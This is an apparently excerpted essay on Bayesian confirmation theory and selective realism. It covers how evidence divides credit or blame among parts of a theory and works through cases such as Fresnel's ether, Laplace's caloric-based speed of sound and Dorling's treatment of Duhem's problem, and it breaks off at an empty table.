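The products add up to 0.46, the overall probability of E, and dividing each product by 0.46 gives the posterior for that row. H1 is true in the first two rows, so its posterior is (0.27 + 0.15)/0.46, or about 0.91. H2 is true in the first and third rows, so its posterior is (0.27 + 0.02)/0.46, or about 0.63. The probability that both claims are true rises from 0.30 to 0.59.

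The evidential credit is therefore 0.31 for H1 and 0.13 for H2. H1 gets more because it makes E much more probable even when H2 is false, whereas H2 changes the probability of E only when H1 is true.

These credits are not shares of a total. They add up to 0.44, but the conjunction gained only 0.29, less than H1 gained by itself. Unlike Shapley values, credences in claims that can be true together need not add up to a particular total, so the two posteriors can add up to 1.54 without contradiction.

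Norton explains in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that the support for a claim depends essentially on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7, for H1 and 0.58/0.34, or about 1.7, for H2. Each likelihood averages over whether the other claim is true or false, weighted by that claim's prior, so the evidence a test provides about one part of a theory depends on how much we already believe the other parts.

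It also makes the trick with the moon of Venus useless. The likelihood of rain given that Venus has a moon is an average over all the auxiliary assumptions that might be true, so we can't change it by picking a convenient one afterwards.

The credit a claim earns also depends on its prior. A claim that we already believe firmly can gain almost nothing from a successful prediction, even if the prediction depended mostly on that claim. If H1 had started at 0.95, for example, the same evidence would have raised it only to 0.99, while H2 would have risen from 0.5 to 0.64. H2 would then have earned more than three times as much credit as H1, although H1 would still have had the higher likelihood ratio.

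### A confirmed whole with a disconfirmed part

Evidence can support a theory while counting against one of its parts. Suppose two new claims are independent and each has a prior probability of 0.5, so that each combination of true and false has a prior of 0.25.

| True claims | Likelihood of the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| First only | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Second only | 0.1 | 0.04 |
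| Neither | 0.7 | 0.29 |

The probability of the conjunction rises from 0.25 to 0.29, because the evidence was more probable given both claims (0.7) than overall (0.6). The probability of the first claim rises to 0.67. But that of the second falls to 0.33, because the evidence has an average probability of 0.4 if that claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. Someone who knew only that the theory as a whole had gained support might wrongly conclude that both parts had.

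Carl Hempel made this inference a requirement in 1945. His *special consequence condition* states that evidence which confirms a claim also confirms everything that follows from it. Any theory entails each of its parts, so evidence that confirms the theory would always confirm each part too.

Rudolf Carnap objected that "confirm" can mean either that the evidence makes a claim highly probable or that it makes the claim more probable than before. As Salmon explains in *Confirmation and Relevance*, Hempel's condition holds for the first meaning and fails for the second. A consequence is always at least as probable as the claim that entails it, so if a theory has a posterior of 0.95, each part has at least 0.95. In our example, the second claim has fallen to 0.33 and the conjunction has risen to 0.29, so the second claim is still more probable. Hempel's condition probably seems so obvious because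 a part is never less probable than the whole theory.

Hempel's condition also implies that evidence can never support two incompatible claims, if we accept that evidence for a claim is evidence against its negation. Yet doctors often find that a result makes several rival diagnoses more likely. Suppose antibiotics fail to cure a patient, and this supports two rival diagnoses, each a different virus. The first diagnosis entails that the second is false. By Hempel's condition, the failure would support that consequence too, and so would count against the second diagnosis even though it supports it.

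However, Hempel's condition has a serious motive. If black ravens support the claim that all ravens are black, we want them to support the prediction that the next raven will be black. Without the condition, support for the prediction needs a separate argument. For example, if the first nine of ten independent tosses of a fair coin land heads, the probability that all ten do rises from 1/1,024 to 1/2, but only because nine parts of that claim have turned out to be true. The probability that the tenth toss lands heads is still 1/2.

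### Adding an irrelevant claim

If a claim H entails the evidence, then so does H together with any other claim X, even an unrelated one. On the hypothetico-deductive account, the evidence therefore confirms both H and the conjunction of H and X. This is the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*, and it remains on Bayesian accounts.

Suppose we draw a card from a full pack and learn that it is red. The probability that it is a heart rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/26, although the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13.

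Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that the conjunction gains support but argue that it gains less. They call X an irrelevant conjunct if adding it to H leaves the probability of the evidence unchanged:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

Whether the conjunction gains less depends on the measure of support:

| Measure of support | Heart | Ace of hearts |
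|---|---|---|
| Posterior minus prior | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2.04 |
| Posterior divided by prior | 2 | 2 |

Hawthorne and Fitelson prove that adding an irrelevant claim X to H always lowers support on the first two measures, provided that H gains support and does not make X certain. On the first measure, the support for the combined claim equals the support for H times P(X | H), which is 1/13 here. On the third measure, adding X does not lower support.

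*Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* (Maher 2004) objects that such answers depend on the measure and only soften the conflict with intuition. One can answer the first objection by rejecting the third measure. The second is harder to answer, because we can't tell from a reduced score for the whole theory which part is irrelevant. A theory with one well-supported part and one irrelevant part can get the same score as a theory whose parts all have weak support.

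Their definition of irrelevance also covers claims that the evidence supports. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90% of the time, and H is the claim that it is biased. The first toss lands heads. The claim that the second toss will land heads is an irrelevant conjunct, because adding it to H doesn't change the probability of the first result. But its probability rises from 0.70 to 0.76, because the first heads makes the coin more likely to be biased. So a claim that adds nothing to a prediction can still gain support when the prediction succeeds, through its connection with the claims that do contribute.

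Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, found a further puzzle about evidence that counts against a theory. Suppose evidence lowers H from 0.5 to 0.2. If X is independent of both and has a probability of 0.1, the conjunction falls from 0.05 to 0.02. By subtraction, H lost 0.3 and the conjunction lost only 0.03, so a scientist could apparently soften bad news by adding irrelevant claims to her theory. Crupi and Tentori prove that none of eight standard measures both reduces the support for a conjunction in the good case and prevents this escape in the bad one. Their own measure does both:

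Z = (posterior − prior) / (1 − prior), if the probability rises

Z = (posterior − prior) / prior, if it falls

Evidence can move the probability of a hypothesis towards 1 or towards 0, and Z is the fraction of the remaining distance that it moves, positive if towards 1 and negative if towards 0. In the card example, Z is 0.33 for the card being a heart and 0.02 for it being the ace of hearts. In the second example, Z is −0.6 for both H and the conjunction.

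Branden Fitelson suggested instead that adding an irrelevant claim to H weakens the effect of both favorable and unfavorable evidence. The conjunction had less probability to lose than H did, so it is not obviously wrong to call its loss smaller. Crupi and Tentori reply that evidence refuting H also refutes every conjunction containing H, so both should get the worst possible score. Under Fitelson's suggestion, the conjunction would get a milder score. This is a good argument for preferring Z. But the choice between measures does not change any posterior probability, and Z still scores a whole claim rather than its parts.

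If we want to know how to divide support, a simpler answer to the problem of irrelevant conjunction is to check each part separately. Learning that the card is red leaves the probability of an ace at 1/13, so the evidence does not support that part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theo Kuipers made a similar reply for the hypothetico-deductive account. He argued that the evidence does not confirm the irrelevant claim by itself, so we can accept that it confirms the conjunction. This result is harmless as long as nobody treats support for the whole as support for each part.

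### Requiring support for every part

Another approach is to say that evidence confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every component of the hypothesis. Nelson Goodman proposed this in 1979, according to the encyclopedia article *Confirmation Theory*. However, it is difficult to define what counts as a component.

We can't count every logical consequence of a theory as one of its parts. "The card is a heart" entails "the card is a heart or it is black", and learning that the card is red lowers the probability of the second statement from 3/4 to 1/2. Any evidence that does not settle an uncertain hypothesis similarly lowers the probability of one of its consequences, so almost nothing would be confirmed if every consequence counted.

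Ken Gemes, who wanted to repair the hypothetico-deductive account, and Gerhard Schurz both defined *content parts* in ways that exclude such consequences. Schurz's definition excludes the statement about the card because we could replace "it is black" with anything and the statement would still follow from "the card is a heart". These definitions let us say that evidence supports one part of a theory and is irrelevant to another.

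However, one theory can have several natural-looking divisions into parts. In the earlier example, the evidence lowered the probability of the second claim from 0.5 to 0.33. But we could state the same theory as "the first claim is true, and the two claims are either both true or both false". The evidence raises the probability of the new second part from 0.5 to 0.58, so it now supports both parts. A definition of content parts can exclude this version only if we take the original two claims as the basic vocabulary. We therefore need a reason, apart from the evidence, for regarding some statements as the real parts of the theory.

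Schurz uses content parts to define *genuine confirmation*. Evidence *fully* genuinely confirms a theory if it raises the probability of every content part that goes beyond the evidence. It *partially* genuinely confirms the theory if it fully genuinely confirms at least one such part and lowers the probability of none. Nine heads do not even partially genuinely confirm that all ten tosses land heads, because the only part that goes beyond the evidence is the tenth toss, and the first nine do not make heads on that toss more probable.

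The stricter version matters because a conjunction can't be more probable than its least probable part. If we learn only about the card's suit, the probability that it's the ace of hearts can't rise above 1/13. Similarly, a theory with one untested part can keep gaining support without ever becoming probable.

But whether evidence supports an untested part depends on the priors, which the laws of probability leave largely open. Nine heads left the probability of heads on the tenth toss at 1/2 because we assumed that the coin was fair. If we had started by treating every possible bias as equally likely, that probability would have risen from 1/2 to 10/11. Norton describes a similar case from Carnap, in which the observed members of a group are evidence about the others only if the prior treats them as correlated. A judgment that evidence genuinely confirms a theory is therefore only as well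 justified as the assumptions that connect the tested parts to the untested ones.

### Using some parts to test another

In 1980 Clark Glymour proposed *bootstrapping*, in which we use some claims of a theory to calculate an instance of another claim from the data. Suppose a theory contains two claims:

1. A spring exerts 3 units of force for each centimetre of stretch.
2. Acceleration equals force divided by mass.

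An experimenter can measure stretch, mass and acceleration, but not force. She stretches the spring by 2 cm and attaches a mass of 2. The force is 6 according to the first claim, so the acceleration should be 3 according to the second. A measurement of 3 would be a positive instance of the second claim, and a measurement of 5 would be a negative instance.

The method answers holism by giving each claim a definite role in the test. A claim that plays no part in the calculation, such as one about the colour of the spring, gets no support. The method also lets evidence support claims about unobserved quantities, which simple generalisation from instances can't do.

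This reasoning may be circular. The experimenter could use the same measurements in reverse, calculating the force from the second claim and checking it against the first. Each claim would then pass a test that assumes the other, and both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. For example, the spring might exert 6 units per centimetre, and the acceleration might be only half of force divided by mass. She would need an independent test, such as hanging a known weight from the spring, to rule this out. A later version of the account excludes the most blatant circular tests, in which the auxiliaries already entail the claim under test, but not this one.

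Several critics also argued that bootstrapping has the same problems as the hypothetico-deductive account because both rely on auxiliary assumptions. An experimenter who can choose the force rule after seeing the acceleration can always get a positive instance.

We can use probabilities to allow for doubt about the auxiliary. Suppose the claim under test has a prior of 0.5 and is independent of the auxiliary before the test. If the auxiliary is true, a successful result has a probability of 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false. If the auxiliary is false, the result has a probability of 0.3 either way.

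| Prior for the auxiliary | Posterior for the claim | Posterior for the auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The less we trust the auxiliary assumption, the less a successful prediction supports the claim. The success also supports the auxiliary assumption somewhat, although nobody set out to test it. Bootstrapping is still useful for showing how a claim and a measurement are connected, but we need the probabilities to say how much support a success provides.

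### When support for one part lowers another

Two claims that start out independent may become dependent once we take a piece of evidence into account, and further support for one can then count against the other.

Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and never otherwise. The two faults are independent, and each has a prior probability of 0.1. The probability of at least one fault is 0.19, so when the car fails to start, the probability of each fault rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. We then test the battery and find it flat. This fully accounts for the failure, so the probability of an empty tank returns to 0.1. If the battery had been fine, the tank would certainly have been empty.

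This is called *explaining away*. Once we have evidence for one sufficient cause, we have less reason to believe in the other. The flat battery removes only the support that the failure to start had given to the hypothesis that the tank is empty, so it doesn't show that the tank is full.

Explaining away doesn't happen every time evidence supports two claims. For two claims that were independent before the evidence, we can tell by comparing two products:

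P(E | both) × P(E | neither) and P(E | first only) × P(E | second only)

If the first product is smaller, support for one claim lowers the probability of the other. For the car, the products are 1 × 0 and 1 × 1, so evidence for one fault makes the other less probable. If the products are equal, the claims remain independent. If the first is larger, support for one claim raises the probability of the other. In the original example, with H1 and H2, the products are 0.09 and 0.05. Learning that H2 is true would raise the probability of H1 from 0.91 to 0.93, and learning that H2 is false would lower it to 0.88.

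## Which parts of a successful theory did the work

Scientists rarely know how probable a result would be under every combination of true and false parts of a theory. *Selective realism* is a simpler approach that gives credit only to the claims scientists used to derive a successful prediction. Philosophers call these claims *working posits* and the theory's other claims *idle posits*.

The view came out of a dispute about science in general. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. In 1981 Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories that had been successful but that scientists now reject. This reply is known as the *pessimistic induction*, because it suggests that our own successful theories may be false too. Selective realists answer that the old theories succeeded because of the parts that were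 right. Their argument has three premises:

1. When a theory correctly predicts something new, the success needs an explanation, because a badly mistaken theory would probably have got it wrong.
2. The best explanation is that the claims used in the derivation are at least approximately true.
3. Claims that played no part in the derivation don't help to explain the success, so they earn nothing from it.

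In this debate, a prediction is usually called *novel* if nobody built the theory to fit it. Some novel successes need little explanation beyond luck. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, gives the example of Immanuel Velikovsky, who predicted in 1950 that the surface of Venus would be hot. He thought that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which had then nearly collided with the Earth. Venus is hot, but the prediction was so vague that any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as a success.

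The third premise is also too strong. As we saw with the biased coin, a claim can gain support through its connection with other claims even if it adds nothing to the prediction. The premise is more plausible if it covers only the support a claim gets from its own role in the derivation.

### Fresnel's waves and the ether

Augustin Fresnel held that light consists of waves in the *ether*, a material medium filling all space. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that, on Fresnel's theory, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The derivation uses these steps:

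1. Every point on the part of a wave that passes the disc sends out a secondary wave.
2. Where secondary waves meet, their displacements add, so they reinforce each other if they are in step and cancel if they are half a wavelength out of step.
3. Brightness is proportional to the square of the total displacement.
4. All points on the disc's edge are equally far from the centre of the shadow, so the waves from the edge arrive there in step.

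We can find the spot's brightness by dividing the passing wave into rings, each half a wavelength farther from the centre of the shadow than the ring inside it. Neighbouring rings nearly cancel, and the total is about half the contribution of the innermost unblocked ring. A small disc changes that contribution very little, so the spot should be nearly as bright as it would be without the disc.

None of these steps depends on what is oscillating, so we can remove the ether from the derivation without losing the prediction.

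It is harder to delete from Fresnel's account of reflection. Suppose light hits a glass surface head-on. We set the amplitude of the incoming wave to 1 and write r for the reflected amplitude and t for the transmitted one. Fresnel assumed that:

1. The displacement is the same on both sides of the surface, so 1 + r = t.
2. The reflected and transmitted waves together carry as much energy as the incoming wave.
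3. The ether is equally stiff in air and glass but denser in glass. For a given amplitude, the energy a wave carries per second is then inversely proportional to its speed.

If light travels n times faster in air than in glass, the last two assumptions give 1 − r² = nt². Together with 1 + r = t, this gives

r = (1 − n)/(1 + n)

For glass with n = 1.5, r is −0.2, so the surface reflects 4% of the light. When light arrives at an angle i, continues at an angle j and vibrates parallel to the surface, the same assumptions give r = −sin(i − j)/sin(i + j).

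Here Fresnel did use a claim about the ether, and the derivation fails if we simply remove it. But the derivation needs only a weaker claim he inferred from it, that the energy flow is inversely proportional to the speed. This is also true of electromagnetic waves in air and glass, so Maxwell's theory gives the same equations without an elastic ether.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

Caloric theory treated heat as a fluid. Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound, which gave a speed about a sixth too low. Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, a paper of 1816, argued as follows:

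1. Newton's formula, the square root of pressure divided by density, gives 282 metres per second, while the measured speed was 337.
2. A sound wave compresses the air, and compression releases heat.
3. The vibrations are too fast for this heat to escape, so it warms the compressed air and raises its pressure more than Newton had allowed.
4. The true speed is therefore Newton's speed times √γ. Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume.
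5. Experiments by Delaroche and Bérard imply that γ is 0.36/0.24, or 1.5.
6. The predicted speed is about 345 metres per second.

Laplace explained the second step by saying that expanded air holds some of its caloric in a latent form, which does not affect its temperature, and that compression releases this caloric. But deriving the formula with √γ requires only that compression warms the air. *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn 1964) derives it from the ordinary gas law and the assumption that no heat leaves during a vibration. Laplace himself kept the basic explanation while he replaced one theory of caloric with another, going through half a dozen versions by Finn's count.

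Laplace derived his value of γ, 1.5, from measurements by Delaroche and Bérard, who had compared equal volumes of air at two pressures. When the pressure was 36% higher, the air gave off 24% more heat as it cooled. Laplace assumed that the heat given off was proportional to the caloric in the air. According to Finn, the correct figure for the extra heat was also 36%. With that figure, Laplace's method would have given γ = 1 and no correction to Newton. His agreement with experiment in 1816 therefore depended on a false assumption and a faulty measurement that happened to compensate for each other.

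In 1823 Laplace used a direct measurement of γ by Gay-Lussac and Welter, 1.3748. After adjusting for water vapour, he calculated the speed of sound as 337.7 metres per second, compared with a new measured value of 340.9. This calculation hardly depended on any theory of heat. Caloric was therefore unnecessary for the formula and the 1823 prediction, but it contributed to the 1816 prediction. We have to specify which success we mean before we can say which claims produced it.

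The novelty of the success is also doubtful, because physicists had known the speed of sound for over a century and Laplace introduced the heating effect to remove the discrepancy between the predicted and measured speeds.

### Where to draw the line

Selective realists agree that only some of a theory's claims deserve credit for its success, but they disagree about which. In 1993 Philip Kitcher distinguished working posits from *presuppositional posits*, which do no work themselves but seem to have to be true if the working posits are. His main example is Fresnel's ether, since waves seemed to need a medium. Matthias Egg notes that Kitcher later preferred the term "idle wheels".

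Stathis Psillos proposed a more exact test in 1999. A hypothesis contributes essentially to a prediction if the other hypotheses can't yield the prediction alone and no other available hypothesis could take its place. Psillos accepts that the ether was essential to the success of the wave theory. He argues that "ether" referred to what we now call the electromagnetic field, which plays the same causal role, and that the mistaken claims about its material make-up were not part of that role. In *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, Myrvold (2019) asks what we would now say about the ether and caloric if physicists had kept the words. He suggests that dropping a term can hide how much of a theory survived.

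John Worrall gives the credit to *structure*, meaning roughly a theory's equations. On this view, Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about the relations his equations express. This fits the case of reflection very well, but it fits other cases less well. Kyle Stanford's *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) gives the example of Francis Galton's law of inheritance. Galton held that parents contribute 1/4 from each side, grandparents 1/8, and so on. We can recover these fractions from modern genetics as averages over a population, but geneticists do not regard them as the structure of inheritance.

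Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, gives a method for removing surplus content from a theory. We work backwards from the prediction, replacing each claim with the weakest of its consequences that still lets us derive the prediction. The method resembles the minimality criterion for circuits, except that it weakens claims instead of removing them. In Vickers's example, someone predicts that a lift won't move because its load is 50 kg too heavy. The prediction succeeds if the load is too heavy by any amount, so its success is no reason to believe the figure of 50 kg.

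### The hindsight objection

Stanford argues that we can identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success only once we have its successor and can see which parts to keep. If so, we can't use selective realism to determine which parts of our present theories to believe, which is what realists wanted to know.

His evidence is that leading scientists insisted on parts of their theories that their successors dropped. Maxwell argued that energy travelling from one body to another must be in some material medium. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of thermal phenomena without a subtle fluid. August Weismann argued that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not have different properties. Each considered carefully what his theory needed and got it wrong, so we should not trust our own judgement about what our theories need.

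Vickers replies that this objection conflates two tasks that realists have. To answer a historical counterexample, they need only show that the false claim in it wasn't needed for the theory's success, and they can do so in hindsight. To say what we should believe now, they need a test that works in advance.

He thinks such a test can at least rule out some claims. In 1913 Niels Bohr correctly predicted the spectral lines of ionised helium by assuming that electrons follow certain orbits with certain energies. The calculation needs only the energies, and later physics kept the energies and abandoned the orbits. Bohr could have noticed at the time, by checking his derivation, that it didn't need the orbits. He might still have believed in them, because it was hard to imagine the energies without them, but he would have known that the prediction was not his evidence for the orbits.

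This reply meets the historical challenge and part of the hindsight objection. Maxwell argued from what he could conceive of, and Stanford's examples show that such arguments are unreliable. His examples are weaker evidence against checking a derivation line by line. But the check only identifies claims the derivation does not need. It does not show that the remaining claims are true, so it largely fails to meet Stanford's demand for a guide to present belief.

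### False claims that did real work

Timothy Lyons collected cases in which scientists used false claims to derive successful predictions. In one of them, a rule of 1764 gives the distances of the planets from the Sun as

r = 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ

where the Earth's distance is 10 and n goes up by one for each planet from Venus outwards, with one value left over for a gap between Mars and Jupiter. For n = 6 the rule gives 196, which is within about 2% of the distance of Uranus, discovered in 1781. There is no part of the rule that we could plausibly keep as a law of nature. Realists can question how impressive the success was, especially since the rule gives 388 for the next planet, Neptune, whose distance is about 301.

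Psillos (1994), in *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat*, argues that the laws of calorimetry and of adiabatic change (compression or expansion without heat loss or gain) did not depend on heat being a substance. Hasok Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, argues instead that beliefs about material caloric were central to the successes of caloric theory. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical evidence can settle the dispute by establishing what Joseph Black and Lavoisier said about whether heat is material.

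But scientists' derivations may not have required everything they believed. In the 1750s, telescope makers built a double lens that removed coloured fringes from images. They took the idea from the human eye, which they wrongly thought removed the fringes with its lens and fluids. Vickers argues that this belief inspired the design but was not part of its derivation. The same distinction would answer Chang if caloric only led Laplace to think about the heat of compression. The distinction does not help with the figure of 1.5, because Laplace calculated it from an assumption about caloric.

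Some cases are hard to explain with either reply. Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula for the fine structure of hydrogen's spectral lines by applying relativity to electrons in elliptical orbits. Electrons don't follow such orbits, yet Paul Dirac's quantum theory gave exactly the same formula in 1928. Vickers (2020), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge*, argues that the old and new theories share enough of the relevant structure to explain the match. This answer is similar to Worrall's, and it works only if we can specify the shared structure without simply pointing to the formula. Tulodziecki (2016), in *Against Selective Realism(s)*, argues that even the refined versions of selective realism fail for a nineteenth-century theory of disease.

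Chang adds that even if a claim did survive into later theories, we could not infer from this that it is true. The replies above do not answer this objection, because they are about which claims produced a success.

### When a weaker claim would have served

When we remove surplus content from a theory, we have to decide where to stop. Any claim P entails "P or Q", whatever Q is, and with a suitable Q this weaker claim may still yield the prediction. P also entails that things behave as if P were true, which is always enough to yield the prediction. If we allowed such replacements, no claim would earn credit.

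Vickers answers that a claim is surplus only if it contributed to the theory's success *because* it entails a weaker claim. Laplace's claim that heat is a fluid contributed to his formula because it implied that compression warms air, not because it implied "heat is a fluid or Q", where Q is a claim a philosopher added two centuries later. This condition excludes artificial disjunctions, but it relies on our judgement about why a claim contributed.

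The answer does not help when we can weaken either of two claims but not both. Suppose we predict that a load will exceed 100 kg because the passengers weigh 60 kg and the luggage weighs 60 kg. If we keep the claim about the luggage, we need only assume that the passengers weigh more than 40 kg, and the same holds the other way round. But if we weaken both claims this way, we can conclude only that the load exceeds 80 kg. So there is no single answer to how much of each claim the prediction needed. Vickers notes this problem and leaves it open.

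We can avoid choosing a unique minimum by asking how much a success should raise our belief in a claim, given what else would have predicted it. In another of Vickers's examples, a doctor assumes that a patient has adenovirus, one of several cold viruses, and correctly predicts how the symptoms will develop. Suppose the prior probability is 0.4 that the patient has some cold virus and 0.1 that the patient has adenovirus. Suppose also that the predicted symptoms have a probability of 0.9 under any illness that leads to them and 0.1 otherwise.

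| Illnesses that lead to the symptoms | Adenovirus, prior | Adenovirus, posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Any cold virus | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Only the adenovirus | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The doctor derived her prediction from the same claim in both cases. Vickers says that the success does not confirm the adenovirus if any cold virus would have led to the symptoms. That is slightly too strong, since the success doubles the adenovirus's probability. But it also doubles the probabilities of the other cold viruses, so it gives her no reason to prefer the adenovirus to them. However many such predictions succeed, the adenovirus's probability can't rise above 0.25, its original share of the cold viruses' total probability. If only the adenovirus leads to the symptoms, further successes could bring its probability close to 1.

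## Dividing the blame when the explanation falls short

If a researcher predicted that a circuit would match the full model, but it recovers only 87% of the model's preference for the right name, her prediction was false, and she has to decide which of her assumptions to give up.

As Duhem pointed out, a false prediction shows that at least one of the premises behind it is wrong, but not which one. Astronomers met this problem, known as *Duhem's problem*, twice with Newton's theory. The orbit of Uranus did not fit the theory together with the assumption that there were seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. Mercury's orbit did not fit either, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but there was none, and Newton's theory was at fault. As Sober notes in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and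 the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004), nothing in the anomalous data or their relation to Newton's theory indicated that the two cases would turn out differently.

### The acceleration of the Moon

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, divides blame with the kind of calculation we used earlier to divide support. His main case is the Moon, whose motion appears to speed up very slowly. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this, and astronomers regarded the agreement as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The corrected calculation did not match the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment.

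The prediction relied on an auxiliary assumption, that nothing was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If friction from the tides slows the Earth, days get longer and the Moon seems to move faster. We can call Newton's theory h and the auxiliary assumption a. Dorling supposes that a typical astronomer had priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, and treated the two as independent. He estimates the likelihood of the observed acceleration as follows:

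- If h and a are both true, it is 0, because together they rule the observation out.
- If a is false, some poorly understood influence is at work. Dorling gives it a 1 in 20 chance of producing an effect with the right sign and roughly the right size, whether or not h is true.
- If only a is true, a rival to Newton's theory must explain the acceleration. Most rivals predicted no such effect, and most of the others predicted one that was far too large. Dorling gives 1/50 of the credence in rivals to theories that would produce the right kind of effect, and those theories also have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the figure. The likelihood is therefore 1/1,000.

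| True premises | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h and a | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h only | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.897 |
| a only | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.100 |

Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The auxiliary takes the blame mainly because of the factor of 1/50. The auxiliary can be true only if some rival to Newton's theory explains the acceleration, and hardly any rival does. The higher prior for Newton's theory matters less. When Dorling exchanged the priors, giving 0.6 to h and 0.9 to a, the posteriors were 0.56 for h and 0.07 for a. The auxiliary still took the blame, even though it had started out more probable. The factor of 1/20 appears in all three surviving rows, so it cancels out.

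If rival theories had explained the acceleration easily, the blame would have fallen on Newton's theory. If every rival had made the observation certain, with or without a, then with the original priors the probability of h would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.15, and that of a only from 0.6 to 0.51. Dorling thinks this is the usual situation in the social sciences. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, while nearly all rival theories predicted a rise. The failed prediction therefore seriously damaged Marx's theory, whatever auxiliary assumptions his defenders might have blamed.

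### When evidence only refutes the conjunction

Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, objects that Dorling's solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's result depends on how badly rival theories explain the observation, which is separate from the fact that h and a failed together. Strevens wants to know what follows from that failure alone.

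Suppose we learn only that h and a are not both true. We delete the first row of the table and rescale the other priors so that they add up to 1. The new probability of h is then P(h and not a) divided by 1 − P(h and a), which we can write as

new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(h and a))

The rule for a is the same with the letters swapped. If the priors are independent, 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, the probability of h falls to 0.9 × 0.4/0.46, or about 0.78, and the probability of a falls to 0.6 × 0.1/0.46, or about 0.13.

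Dorling's table would give the same results if its three surviving rows had equal likelihoods. The refutation alone would therefore have lowered the probability of Newton's theory to 0.78, but its rivals' low likelihoods raise it to 0.897.

When the premises are independent, the less probable one always loses the larger fraction of its probability. A failed test of a doubtful claim is therefore much more informative if the auxiliary assumptions are highly probable. If the claim h starts at a probability of 0.5 and the auxiliary assumptions a start at 0.6, a failed test lowers h to 0.29, but if a starts at 0.99, it lowers h to 0.01. Strevens recommends testing a hypothesis with the most probable auxiliaries available.

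Fitelson and Waterman replied in 2005 that evidence that refutes a conjunction rarely does only that. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, repeat Fitelson and Waterman's lottery example. Suppose there are twelve tickets. One claim is that the winning ticket is among 1 to 5 or is 11, and the other is that it is among 4 to 9, so each has a probability of 1/2. We then learn that the winner is among 1 to 3 or 6 to 9. This excludes tickets 4 and 5, the only ones that would make both claims true, so by Strevens's rule both claims should fall to 0.4. But the first falls to 3/7 and the second rises to 4/7, because the evidence also excludes tickets 10, 11 and 12.

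Strevens offers his rule only for evidence with no other significant bearing on the premises, so he does not deny that such cases exist. Fitelson and Waterman prefer Dorling's approach because it covers both kinds of case, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* (2024) also favours it over Strevens's. Strevens's rule is still a reasonable starting point for someone who has no idea how probable the result would be under the alternatives.

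### Where the numbers come from

In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Mayo (1996) argues that calculations like Dorling's reconstruct a scientist's verdict without showing that it was right. A scientist whose opinions about the theory and the auxiliary were swapped would blame the theory instead, and Bayes's theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of opinions to the other.

Dorling's result with exchanged priors is only a partial reply, because Mayo exchanges the likelihoods too. The figure of 1/50 is an estimate of what a nineteenth-century astronomer would have believed about every alternative to Newton's theory, including those nobody had thought of. Salmon considered such likelihoods intractable, since estimating them would mean predicting the future course of science.

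Mayo's alternative is to test the auxiliary assumptions separately. A claim passes a *severe test* if it would very probably have failed that test were it false. In 1919, for example, one set of eclipse photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the Sun bends starlight. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. His belief in Einstein's theory did not persuade his opponents, and his case rested on an analysis of the data which showed that the mirror was responsible.

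In the Moon case, Mayo distinguishes having no grounds to rule out tidal friction from having positive grounds to blame it. The mismatch left astronomers with no grounds to rule it out, which was enough to protect Newton's theory. But Dorling, with a posterior of 0.003, treats the auxiliary as almost certainly false, based on the mismatch and some opinions about rival theories. Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, adds that scientists do not accept an explanation of an anomaly until there is independent evidence for it. Rowbottom (2010), in *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, also argues that auxiliaries can earn support by surviving tests, and that scientists can use this support to decide what to do after a failure.

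Sober keeps the likelihoods but does without the priors. He imagines a patient who tests positive for tuberculosis with a kit from one of two companies, and we don't know which. Each company has tried its kit on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without, which gives these estimates of the probability of a positive result:

| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
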